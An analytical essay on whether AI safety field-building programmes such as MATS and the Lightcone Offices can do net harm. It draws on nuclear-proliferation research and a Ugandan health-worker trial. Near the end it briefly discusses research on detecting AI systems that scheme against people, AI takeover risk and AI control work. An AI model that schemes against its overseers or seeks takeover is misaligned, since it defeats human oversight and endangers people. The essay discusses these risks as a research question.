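Programmes can damage their shared reputation even when each makes a sensible choice for itself. Suppose each of 20 programmes can gain 3 units by doing something that makes outsiders trust the whole field a little less. Each time one does, all 20 lose half a unit, including the one responsible. A programme that does this alone gains 2.5 overall, but the losses across all 20 add up to 10. If all of them do it, each gains 3 and loses 10. A director who looks only at her own programme has no reason to stop,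 so a large funder who pays for many programmes is in a better position to prevent it.

An institution is captured when outside incentives or newcomers steer it away from its purpose. Competition can at worst reduce a programme's good to nothing, but a captured programme keeps its money, staff and reputation and uses them for something else. If it used to do 10 units of good and now does 10 units of harm, the net loss is 20 units. The more a programme has achieved, the more there is to capture, which is why Habryka worries about growth.

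Capture is also the hardest of the four to recognise. If safety researchers become more optimistic about alignment after moving to AI companies, their employers' interests may have changed their minds, or they may have learned something. To tell which, you would need to know whether people who saw the same evidence but didn't work for the companies also became more optimistic.

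## Can good and bad programmes be told apart in advance?

A donor has to decide whether to fund a programme before anyone knows what its graduates will do. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Habryka gave his best short test for telling good programmes from bad ones. He considers a programme bad if it mostly moves people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good if it puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, with some grounding in accurate beliefs.

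Good intentions and good teaching don't count under this test. A fellowship with excellent mentors and sincere students could still fail because of the incentives its graduates face once they have jobs.

### Why research doesn't appear in the test

Most safety fellowships would want donors to ask whether their graduates do useful research. Habryka leaves this question out because he thinks very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research. In the same discussion, he argued that most of their impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the danger. He also sees value in building tools that could help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. He thinks most current alignment work is useless, but he says the same about most work in any field, and his view of where the impact comes from doesn't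 depend on that judgement.

If research achieves little, you have to judge a safety job at an AI company by its other effects. Suppose a researcher there does 10 units of good through her papers and 3 units of harm by making her employer look safer than it is, for a total of plus 7. Someone who thinks the papers do only 1 unit of good would put her total at minus 2 and conclude that the fellowship that placed her has done harm.

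But research and public understanding are hard to separate. The MP who spoke about superintelligence in the House of Commons relied on Apollo's experiments, and Habryka accepts that safety researchers have produced some evidence about how hard alignment is. Another commenter argued that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, whatever they go on to do. Habryka doubted that this would stop anyone from writing for the public or talking to policymakers, and said he would see it as a benefit if it meant fewer recruits for the AI companies.

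### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

Habryka once closed one of his own projects partly because he thought it might be doing harm. The project was an office in Berkeley that Lightcone opened in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* estimates that 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and people who came to parties. Lightcone paid about $70,000 a month in rent and $35,000 for food and drink. In January 2023 Habryka and Pace told users it would close in March.

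Habryka had assumed that the community around the office was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow would help the world. He had doubted this for some time, and the collapse of FTX greatly strengthened his doubts. By January he thought harm was likely enough that he couldn't justify spending so much on projects that "pretty indiscriminately" grew everything around him. He wasn't certain, and thought he might well return to building the community later.

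Pace thought the community was attracting careerists. He wrote that many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice people, or had noticed how freely the community handed out money. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out what the community rewarded, because both kinds of newcomer asked such similar questions.

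Lightcone's admission rules may have helped such people. Lightcone admitted people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing in the wider community, such as those with major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace said this second criterion had dominated many of his choices over the previous year. It relies on other people's judgement, and would presumably have admitted Bankman-Fried before November 2022.

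Habryka also complained of pressure over what people could discuss. Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments on subjects such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously and whether gene drives were a good way to fight malaria, or to threaten the people who wrote them. None of the people who asked had first posted a reply arguing their side. He regretted giving in to similar pressure himself by keeping interesting but socially awkward people out of the office.

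He distrusted his own motives too. He felt alienated as his surroundings became more professional, and threatened by the growing importance of machine learning skills. He observed that people who feel this way often come up with fancy rationalisations for preferring how things used to be. This is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts harm, because they can mistake a field full of ambitious strangers for a corrupt one just because it is unfamiliar.

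The closure doesn't show whether he was right. Pace also had practical reasons, such as the cost of running two sites and how few new collaborations had started in the office. Most users could carry on with the same work elsewhere, and Pace offered to put anyone who wanted to keep their room in touch with the company that rented it out. When he interviewed users about the closure, he learned of several benefits of the office. The people running an office can therefore miss some of its benefits for a year and a half, and a donor reading an application will miss a lot more.

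In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure was renovating an old Berkeley inn, which became Lighthaven. A reader later asked why it was running what looked like a grander version of the office it had closed. Habryka answered that Lighthaven mostly hosts events. It has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's staff, while over 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old office. Lightcone also chooses more carefully whom to support and brings in more people from neighbouring communities.

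The other big change is that Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides. Habryka thinks this makes people less sycophantic, and he now favours charging whenever possible, even if it prevents some worthwhile arrangements. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. Habryka's December 2025 fundraising post says the venue earned $3.2 million that year and cost $3.6 million.

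In 2024 Lightcone set many of its prices at the midpoint between the most a client said it would pay and what Lightcone estimated the event would cost to run. A client willing to pay $50,000 for an event that costs $30,000 would pay $40,000, and one willing to pay only $20,000 would go elsewhere. Users of the free office never had to say what it was worth to them. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, makes a similar case for charging. He was glad when effective altruism conferences began selling tickets, because the sales gave some evidence that people valued the conferences.

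Charging for events is a good way to get rid of useless ones but not harmful ones, because a price reflects what an event is worth to the buyer. An AI company that wants to recruit engineers can pay far more for a weekend at Lighthaven than a charity that wants to brief legislators.

### Judging the organisers

Bergal prefers to judge individual projects by the people who run them and the people they affect. A funder can do some of this before a project starts by talking to applicants and to people who have worked with them. She expects organisers to be thoughtful and know the field well, but she also says programmes and events can achieve a lot without being exceptionally good, which makes them a good bet for a wider range of people.

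Organisers who know the field well can still get surprising results. One commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping Yudkowsky's institute recruit at workshops on AI risk. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided by the end of the workshop to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and has been there since.

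The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but warns that recruiters have a big effect on people they hardly know. A few hours with a recruiter might change what someone does for decades. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused about what would help.

Habryka judges organisers too. He told Chen that he had advised about two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field they wanted to support. He made a tentative exception for Chen. In his reply to Kidd, he said he was most excited about founders with good strategic judgement, and that they should demonstrate it by publishing their thinking. Funders can check this more easily than thoughtfulness, because they can read the essays before giving any money.

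He wrote that the best organisations seemed to have founders who wrote a lot, but that even this wasn't a great predictor, and he didn't really know what was. Four months later, he said he could confidently predict which classes of capacity building would do harm. Both statements could be true, because someone can predict how a class will do overall without knowing how each member will do, as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. But most donors have to choose between particular organisations.

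### Judging the participants

MATS tried to screen its participants. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* describes how MATS advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels, paid less than an industry internship and required the equivalent of an introductory course on AI safety. A month into the in-person part of the programme, participants had to submit a research plan describing the danger they were working on, how their project would help, and what they would produce by when.

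These filters give MATS useful early information about what applicants know and what they say they care about, but not about which job they will take in two years. The pay filter has probably weakened as MATS has become better known, because people will accept a few months of lower pay for something that helps them get a very well-paid job. One person who took part in both an early and a recent programme suggested that MATS should say plainly that AI could kill everyone, partly to put off applicants who had heard the programme would look good on a CV.

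By November 2025 Kidd was much less worried about the field growing too fast. He argued that even if outreach attracts many weak candidates, the field can keep standards high for research grants and for later-stage programmes such as MATS. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If necessary, funders could also slow the field's growth by giving less money.

Habryka replied that many of the people you turn away think they deserve the field's resources and start working against whoever is doing the selecting, which makes every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, groups of them try to worsen the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards. Kidd said that MATS hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, but wondered whether it might come with time.

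High standards also work only if they measure the right thing. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in 25 on the basis of programming skill will produce excellent programmers whom AI companies will want to hire.

### Five kinds of programme

The verdicts below come from applying Habryka's short test to five common types of programme. He didn't classify any programmes in the March 2026 exchange, and he might reject any of these verdicts.

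**A research fellowship with many alumni at AI companies** is a borderline case. Kidd estimated in 2025 that about 22% of MATS alumni were working on safety at for-profit companies and about 2% on capabilities at frontier labs. Together that is roughly a quarter, so MATS doesn't "mostly" send people to such places. But many of the others do technical research elsewhere, where they get ahead by publishing papers, which isn't quite the same as helping others understand the situation. If you weight alumni by talent and think the best ones join the companies, MATS could easily fail the test.

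A student group's results depend on where its members go next, which takes years to find out. Of the people Bergal interviewed who got involved at Harvard, Kaufman went to Redwood, Wu to OpenAI, and Max Nadeau to Coefficient Giving, where he helps decide which technical research gets funded. Wu's job counts against the group, and Nadeau's might too if influence over grants is a form of personal power. A new group has no record, so a donor would have to guess from similar groups.

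**A journalism fellowship** passes most clearly. Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI, puts people in a profession where they succeed by explaining things and are embarrassed by factual errors. Journalists also have incentives to chase readers and keep their sources inside AI companies happy, but these are weaker than a company's interest in its own products.

The two halves of the test conflict for a government placement scheme. An adviser's job is to help officials understand AI, but people in government often get ahead by gaining influence and being loyal to their boss. A scheme that places people in a parliament's research service should pass, since legislators from every party need to trust what it tells them. One that places them in ministers' private offices should probably fail, even if those ministers are the ones who could act on AI.

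LessWrong, a discussion site, should pass the test because its writers gain standing by explaining things to readers who like to point out mistakes. Habryka runs the site, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But readers also vote for what they already agree with, and he admits that online forums can make people's judgement either better or worse.

The most valuable and most harmful programmes might both be ones the test can't classify. A programme that places one capable adviser with a president during a crisis could matter more than a thousand good articles, and it would also give that adviser a lot of personal power.

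### Would two judges agree?

Kidd and Habryka have both seen MATS up close, but they disagreed about whether its participants were getting better or worse. Kidd thought standards had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka found it obvious that the median participant had become worse, and said that half of participants could no longer really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was false, and cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test.

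Habryka suspected that the ratings had gone up because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct, but he saw it as a good thing. They came to agree on much of what had changed but disagreed about whether it was an improvement. The person who had taken part in both an early and a recent programme guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the early one also had more very incompetent people.

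Judges who use Habryka's test would probably have the same trouble. They could easily agree that a graduate works at Google DeepMind, but not on whether her main incentive there is to build more powerful AI. Suppose two judges each sort 20 programmes into ten good and ten bad. If they guessed at random, they would agree on about ten. If they agree on 14, they are only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a weak basis for a grant.

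The test's failures are also easy to explain away. Suppose a fellowship's graduate joins an AI company and then publishes damaging evidence about the company's safety practices. Someone who had predicted harm could call her an exception, or could say that her real incentive was to impress safety researchers outside the company. Either might be true, but someone who can always give one of these explanations never has to admit a mistake. Habryka also says his full method doesn't fit in a sentence, so he could disown any verdict that the short version gets wrong.

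However, he does not seem to want to avoid being proved wrong. He offered Kidd a bet on how well a group of new safety organisations would turn out over five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges. The bet would at least commit him to a prediction before the results came in.

### Writing that inspires the wrong people

The test works worst for ideas. *Superintelligence* and the Singularity Summit were attempts to help people understand advanced AI, so both should pass, but both played a part in the founding of leading AI companies. A book doesn't put its readers in any position, so a test about positions misses most of a book's effects.

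LessWrong has the same problem. In his fundraising post, Habryka wrote that ideas from the site had heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He offered this as evidence that the site reaches people who make important decisions, but a critic could cite it as evidence that the site helped start the race. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the following few years, which had over 9 million views in 2025. Habryka thinks its forecasts were too fast. He guesses that the attention did good, but says this isn't obvious.

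Accurate writing can also do harm because of who wrote it. One donor whom Habryka quotes in the post gave Lightcone $10,000 despite this concern. The donor thinks the outcome may depend on whether powerful people take the danger seriously, which may depend on whether they associate it with respected professors or with "nerdy weirdos". If so, LessWrong might have done harm by being right too early and too visibly.

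Habryka allows for organisations that have the opposite effect from their class, so he could treat the AI companies as exceptions, but these exceptions may matter more than the rest of the class combined. He could instead extend the test to the audience, by asking what people will gain if they act on what they learn. A talk about how powerful AI could become is riskier for an audience of investors than for one of civil servants, because the investors can make money by building it. An event organiser can apply this test when drawing up a guest list, but the publisher of a public website can't choose who reads it. An essay that persuades a legislator to regulate AI may also persuade a talented programmer to build it.

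## Have other fields found capacity building that predictably does harm?

Researchers have found at least one fairly clear case, in rural Uganda. When a charity started paying local health workers, households became less likely to get any care in villages that already had a government health worker, but much more likely to in villages without one. You could have told the two kinds of village apart before the charity arrived by asking each village chief whether a health worker was there.

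Political scientists have similarly asked whether training another country's nuclear scientists and supplying it with reactors helps it to build a bomb. They still disagree, partly for reasons that would also make AI safety programmes hard to study. Neither case shows whether a fellowship like MATS does good or harm.

### From power stations to bombs

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The idea is in the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons, also gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

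Nuclear bombs and nuclear power stations need much of the same knowledge and equipment. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes several ways in which an energy programme could help a country get a bomb. A power reactor produces plutonium, which a country with a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel. A country that enriches uranium to make reactor fuel can enrich it further to make weapons. The programme also trains physicists and engineers who could later work on a bomb, and it creates a nuclear bureaucracy that might lobby for one to increase its own budget. A government can also buy suspicious equipment more easily if it can say that it only wants electricity.

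*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann found further evidence in the histories of the Indian and Pakistani weapons programmes, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

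If he is right, people trained scientists for a good purpose, and on average the training made a disaster more likely. That is quite close to what Habryka says about AI safety.

But these agreements weren't given out at random. A country that fears its neighbour and secretly wants the option of a bomb might sign an agreement, get a reactor, and start a weapons programme ten years later, yet it might have built the bomb without the agreement. Fuhrmann himself argued in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) that suppliers choose whom to help for strategic reasons, so the countries that get help differ from the rest before any help arrives. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, but not for a secret intention. The finding that help matters most to threatened countries fits Fuhrmann's theory, but you would also expect it if threatened countries tended to want both reactors and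 bombs.

### Dangerous help and ordinary help

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) looked only at "sensitive" nuclear transfers, which include weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It found that these transfers were an important reason why some countries acquire nuclear weapons and others don't. This is evidence that the risk depends on the kind of programme, though most people could have guessed that supplying an enrichment plant is riskier than teaching physics.

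In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. The programme supports projects in medicine, farming and the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. According to Miller, they found that countries that received help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. If the help caused this, the programme has undone some of the work of the agency's inspectors.

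Miller thinks people have overstated the danger of nuclear energy programmes. He accepts that they make it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that they also create political obstacles. An energy programme attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies, which can watch its reactors and scientists and infiltrate its dealings with foreign suppliers. Its facilities generally come under international inspection. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions.

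Dartmouth College's *Nuclear Energy Programs do not Increase Likelihood of Proliferation* (2017) reports that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed. It also reports that more than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened in the 1950s, and that only five of them started after beginning an energy programme.

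Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they studied different things. Miller counted countries that were producing nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. A country can sign several agreements and train hundreds of scientists without building a power station. A significant difference is also hard to find when so few countries have sought the bomb. If an energy programme raised the risk by half, a study with 15 or 20 weapons-seekers could easily miss it.

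Jacques Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller, using the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civilian cooperation may often make developing countries worse at building nuclear weapons. One country can't show how often this happens, but if it happens in many others, then ordinary help doesn't even improve a country's ability to build a bomb on average. Scholars have therefore given every possible answer about the sign of ordinary nuclear help's effect, even though they had far better data than anyone has on AI safety.

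Miller also raises a problem for anyone checking a forecast of harm. He attributes the political obstacles largely to officials who had feared since the 1940s that reactors would spread bombs and took steps to prevent it. The forecast may have been a good guess about what would happen if nobody intervened, and may look wrong now partly because officials acted on it. Similarly, if AI safety funders believed Habryka and attached strict conditions to the programmes he distrusts, those programmes might turn out fine, and he would look mistaken.

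### The charity and the government health workers

A charity in Uganda picked villages at random, so researchers could avoid the problem of who chooses to get help. Erika Deserranno, Aisha Nansamba and Nancy Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, followed 127 poor villages where the government began recruiting volunteer health workers around mid-2009. The volunteers visited homes with pregnant women or small children, gave advice and handed out basic medicines. The government wanted two in each village, but a year later 73 villages had one and 54 had none.

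In June 2010 a large international charity entered 66 of the 127 villages, 36 of which already had a government worker. It hired local people to do much the same job as the government workers, but let them earn money by selling soap, cooking oil and other household goods on their visits. These workers made about $19 a month. The charity surveyed households just before it arrived and again in December 2012, and the researchers compared the villages it had entered with the others.

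In villages that had no government worker before the charity arrived, the share of households that had received care from any health worker in the past year rose by 31.1 percentage points. In villages that had one, the share fell by 13.8 points, or nearly a quarter. Because the charity chose its villages at random, its arrival almost certainly caused both changes.

Villages that had no health worker before the programme gained nearly one each, and villages that already had one gained about one for every two villages. An evaluator who counted only health workers would have called the programme a success everywhere, including the places where fewer families were getting care.

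Care fell because the charity hired the government health worker in about half of the villages that had one, which gave her a reason to spend her time selling soap. Other surveys suggest that government volunteers spent about ten hours a week on health work, while the charity's workers spent perhaps three to five on free health services. The volunteers who applied to the charity also seem to have cared more about money than those who didn't, but that can't fully explain the fall, because the same person was doing the job before and after. Habryka's test for AI safety programmes also covers the incentives people face in their new positions, and here the change in incentives seems to have mattered a great deal.

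Deserranno and colleagues then divided the villages by whom the charity had hired. The figures below show the change that followed its arrival.

| Type of village | Households receiving any care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker beforehand | +33.4 points | −83.7 |
| Charity hired the government worker | −23.7 points | +63.6 |
| Charity hired someone else as a second worker | +7.0 points | −39.4 |

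The figures on infant deaths are alarming but less reliable than the figures on care. The charity chose whom to hire and tended to hire the government worker in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways too. The researchers adjusted for village size and several other characteristics but still call these comparisons descriptive.

The numbers of deaths are also small. The number of participating households and their birth rate suggest roughly 15 births per village in the data, or about 270 in the 18 or so villages where the charity hired the government worker. An increase of 63.6 deaths per 1,000 births would be about 17 deaths. The benefit in the villages with no government worker also looks too large. It implies that one part-time health worker prevented 72% of infant deaths, whereas the researchers cite evidence that visits before and after birth cut infant deaths by 34% in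 rural sub-Saharan Africa.

Nobody could have predicted the extra deaths just from knowing that a village had a government worker. They would also have needed to know whom the charity was going to hire, because it hired the government worker in about half of such villages and somebody else in the other half. The average of the two estimates is an increase of about 12 deaths per 1,000 births, which is too small to be confident about with so few births.

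In the journal version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), Deserranno and colleagues report that the charity often hired the government worker where skilled people were scarce, and hired a second person where they were more plentiful. A charity could find out how many qualified people live in a village before going there, which would help it predict whether it will hire the government worker. The abstract of this version leaves out infant deaths and focuses on government services, where the evidence is stronger.

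The charity also seems to have disrupted schooling. In villages without a government health worker, its arrival reduced the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89%. The researchers think teachers were taking part-time jobs with the charity, but they had no data on the teachers. Someone evaluating a health programme would normally have no reason to check whether schools were open.

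### A similar programme that saved lives

Martina Björkman Nyqvist, Andrea Guariso and colleagues found much better results from the same type of programme in *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* (2019). They ran a randomised trial in Uganda with 7,000 households in 214 villages, working with the charities Living Goods and BRAC. Here too, local people visited homes, gave health advice and sold products. After three years, deaths among children under five had fallen by 27%, at a cost of about $68 for each year of life saved.

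Deserranno and colleagues compared the two trials. Across all the villages in their own, smaller trial, the charity had no clear effect on care or health, because gains in some villages cancelled losses in others. Infant deaths fell by 9 per 1,000 births, which could have been chance, compared with 17 in the larger trial. The charities in the larger trial also displaced much less government care. The share of households using a government worker fell by 3.2 percentage points there, compared with 18.5 in the smaller trial.

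Both results would make sense if fewer villages in the larger trial had a government worker to begin with. That is plausible, but the larger trial didn't record which villages had one, so nobody can check.

A donor who reads both studies should probably support this kind of programme and ask the charity to stop hiring government workers. Deserranno and colleagues recommend that charities set wages with the local labour market in mind and coordinate with the government. The charity they studied would have found coordination difficult, because the government had no central record of where its own health workers were.

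### What AI safety has and lacks

Everyone agrees that infant deaths are bad, and nearly everyone who studies nuclear weapons would prefer fewer countries to have them. AI safety has fairly good records of where people work, but no such agreement about which jobs are good. Evaluators might still agree on smaller losses, such as a safety charity losing its director to a new organisation. The closed schools in Uganda were a loss of this sort, because people can agree that schools should be open without a theory of development.

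The field also has many university groups and thousands of former course students to study, but data on them may help little if most of the harm comes from rare events such as the founding of OpenAI. Research on nuclear agreements had a similar problem. Fuhrmann had data on more than 2,000 agreements, but so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that scholars could still disagree about what the agreements did.

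Villages are also easier to compare than AI safety programmes because they are fairly separate. A health worker mostly visits homes in her own village, so the villages that the charity didn't enter show roughly what would have happened without it. AI safety programmes share donors, senior staff and a reputation. If a fellowship made legislators trust the whole field less, an organisation unconnected to the fellowship would suffer as much as one that worked with it every day, and comparing the two would show no difference. A study like the one in Uganda could therefore detect whether a new programme takes staff from existing ones, but it would probably miss damage to the field's reputation, even if that damage were much larger.

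None of the AI safety evaluations by MATS, Kairos or Arkose used random assignment. The nuclear studies didn't either, which is one reason they remain disputed.

The researchers in Uganda used a condition that was known beforehand and that a village chief could report in a minute. It is also easy to tell whether a nuclear agreement covers an enrichment plant. Habryka's test is much harder to apply because it depends on a judgement about incentives.

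In the Ugandan cases, the same charity ran the same programme each time. The programme did good on its own and harm when it was added to another, so its effect depended on who was already working in the village. Looking at the type of programme, as Habryka does, or at the organisers, as Bergal does, would not have identified the harmful cases.

In AI safety, someone could record similar facts in advance, such as whether a university already has a group and who runs it. Senior people are scarce in the field, as health workers were in those villages. Nobody has tested whether the Ugandan pattern carries over to AI safety. If it does, a well-paid new programme would do the most good at a university with no AI safety group, and could do harm at one where it hired the only person able to run the existing group.

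## Can anyone know whether such work is good or bad overall?

Habryka and Bergal disagree about which capacity building does good, but both think a well-informed person can make a reasonable guess. Some people who have thought hard about the question doubt this. If the doubters are right, Habryka has no grounds for calling a class of programmes predictably bad for the world, and Bergal has no grounds for expecting most efforts to be very positive.

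### Barely better than a coin toss

In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked whether you could be 60% confident that a well-defined safety project would do good, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", by which he meant only just above even. Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic, which his wife co-founded.

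One of his examples was research on detecting when an AI is scheming against people and stopping it. Companies might adopt the new method instead of one that would have worked better. Or the method might work well enough that they feel safe and stop looking for other problems. Wiblin added that people who want to seize power could use the method to make an AI obey them.

Karnofsky worries about AI systems taking over the world and also about the wrong people doing so with AI's help. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, includes a similar point by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. A government can regulate a few AI companies more easily than many, but having only a few people control such a powerful technology could turn out very badly.

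Suppose a licensing law cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes power. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 50% will think the law removes 5 points of risk and adds 1, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 will think the law removes only 0.01 points and adds 1. According to Wiblin, similarly well-informed people hold each view. They would disagree about whether a fellowship that trains the law's supporters does good, even if they agreed about what its graduates achieve.

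Karnofsky thinks most work on AI affects policy somehow, because politicians will respond to how solvable the problems look. He also mentions smaller accidents, such as a good researcher annoying the wrong person. That is easy to do in AI, because some group is always trying to achieve the opposite of what you want.

He still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, and he tells listeners to look for jobs in it. A slightly better than even chance of improving something enormous could be worth more than near certainty of improving something small. But that also depends on how large the possible harms are, and a few may be enormous.

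Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would have only a 51% chance of helping, and Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better. If 2,500 projects each had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, and their outcomes were independent, there would be about an 84% chance that they did more good than harm in total. But if they all depended on the answer to the same question, such as whether it helps to have careful people inside AI companies, they would succeed or fail together and the chance would stay at 51%. Programmes of the same kind may well share a mistaken assumption about such a question. Karnofsky also warned that someone who sets out to double the field might do it in a harmful way.

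### Futures that nobody has thought of

Nobody can foresee most effects of their actions, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks this often isn't a problem. Suppose you leave home a minute late and delay a stranger, who then has different children, one of whom starts a war. You have just as much reason to think leaving on time would lead to a war, so you can ignore both possibilities. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) argued that the problem arises when you have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects and can't weigh them against one another. A fellowship that trains people to make AI safer, and also helps them get jobs making it more powerful, could be such a case.

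DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that this problem affects every attempt to do good for everyone, now and in the future. He starts from unawareness, his term for the fact that many of the futures that matter have never occurred to anyone. This differs from not knowing how a die will land, since you can list the numbers that might come up. People who wrote about the dangers of AI in 2005, for example, probably didn't list the founding of OpenAI among the possible results of their work.

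The possibilities you have thought of are also a poor guide to the rest. Suppose the staff of a fellowship can name seven ways it might do good and three ways it might do harm. That would be encouraging if the ten were a random sample of everything the fellowship might do, but people who run fellowships like to act, so benefits may come to mind more easily, and they mostly talk to people with similar interests. A very cautious person might be biased the other way. DiGiovanni thinks that nobody knows whether the overall bias is toward benefits or harms, and that you can't assume it is zero just because you don't know.

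Even the possibilities that people discuss are vague. After an AI takeover, the AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1% of the universe to people. If the first outcome is worth 0 and the second is worth 10, a takeover has an expected value of 2 with an 80% chance of paperclips and 8 with a 20% chance. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to settle on either figure, or on one in between.

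Each action therefore has a range of expected values. Say that funding a fellowship is worth +30 on one reasonable set of probabilities and −20 on another. Averaging them to get +5 would require another arbitrary choice, to give the two equal weight. DiGiovanni uses a stricter rule, which philosophers call maximality, under which one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. Otherwise you can't rank them. Finding one more unit of benefit would shift the range to −19 to +31, but you still couldn't say whether funding the fellowship was better than doing nothing.

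He applies this to AI control. He guesses that working on it could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1, since the research might also speed up AI or make companies complacent. He admits that he made up these numbers, but argues that anyone who gave a narrower range would be making theirs up too.

Greaves and MacAskill rejected this sort of conclusion in 2021. They didn't think any reasonable set of probabilities would imply that efforts against AI risk save as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimated how badly such efforts could backfire. He also disagrees with Karnofsky, who thinks your chance of doing good is a little above 50%, because he thinks you can't say even that much.

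His argument is most convincing about the very distant future, because nobody has useful evidence about some of the things he thinks might matter, such as dealings with alien civilisations. It is less convincing about the next 20 years, when most of what happens will depend on companies, governments and voters, which people know something about.

### Building a movement or saving money

DiGiovanni rejects one of the main arguments for capacity building, which is that if nobody knows what to do now, you could give money, knowledge and influence to people who will know more later. He discusses two kinds of capacity building. The high-footprint kind includes building movements, spreading values and gaining influence over how companies or governments handle AI. The low-footprint kind includes saving money, getting to know a few people who share your priorities, and doing research that you share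 selectively.

One high-footprint example is a fellowship that places people in Washington to help the United States win the AI race, because its founders want democracies to shape the future. The fellowship might help democracies do that, but it might also speed up the race and so make it more likely that everyone loses control of AI. DiGiovanni thinks such side effects are hard to avoid because influence depends on many things, such as money, allies and access to advanced AI, and someone who gains more of one may lose some of another.

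MATS, BlueDot and the student groups are all high-footprint. LessWrong is too, since DiGiovanni puts efforts to make civilisation wiser in the same category. His argument therefore counts equally against the work Habryka likes and the work Habryka distrusts.

Even saving money, which seems much safer, could do harm. Suppose a donor sets aside $1 million until a very promising project comes along. Other donors might follow her example, and an urgent project that would have done a lot of good might close for lack of money. The donor can't rule this out, and DiGiovanni thinks she can't weigh it precisely against the benefits of waiting.

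Quiet research has a similar problem. Suppose that without research you will later choose an action worth between −50 and +50, depending on which probabilities you use, and that with research you will choose one worth between +1 and +10. Doing the research looks far better because its expected value is positive whichever probabilities you use, but on the probabilities that make the first action worth +50, it leaves you at least 40 units worse off. Under the maximality rule, you therefore have no reason to do the research.

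This is hard to accept. Most people would take it as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

### Past success and simple rules

The essayist Brian Tomasik asks what an altruist in 1800 should have done. He suggests promoting peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help people cooperate. These still look like good choices now, even though an altruist in 1800 would have known nothing about nuclear weapons or computers, so perhaps they are worth promoting today.

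DiGiovanni answers that two centuries on one planet are a small test. Events in that period depended mostly on economics and human nature, but the far future may depend on things nobody has seen yet. You also have to choose which goal to judge the past by. Someone in 1800 who cared above all about saving souls might regard modern philosophy as a disaster. AI safety has an even weaker record to extrapolate from, because people disagree about whether its first 20 years did good.

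Another reply, which Christiano has defended, is to trust simple arguments. If each step in an argument has an 80% chance of being right, a five-step argument has only a 33% chance of holding. It therefore seems sensible to favour programmes that can be justified by a short argument, such as "legislators who understand AI will pass better laws".

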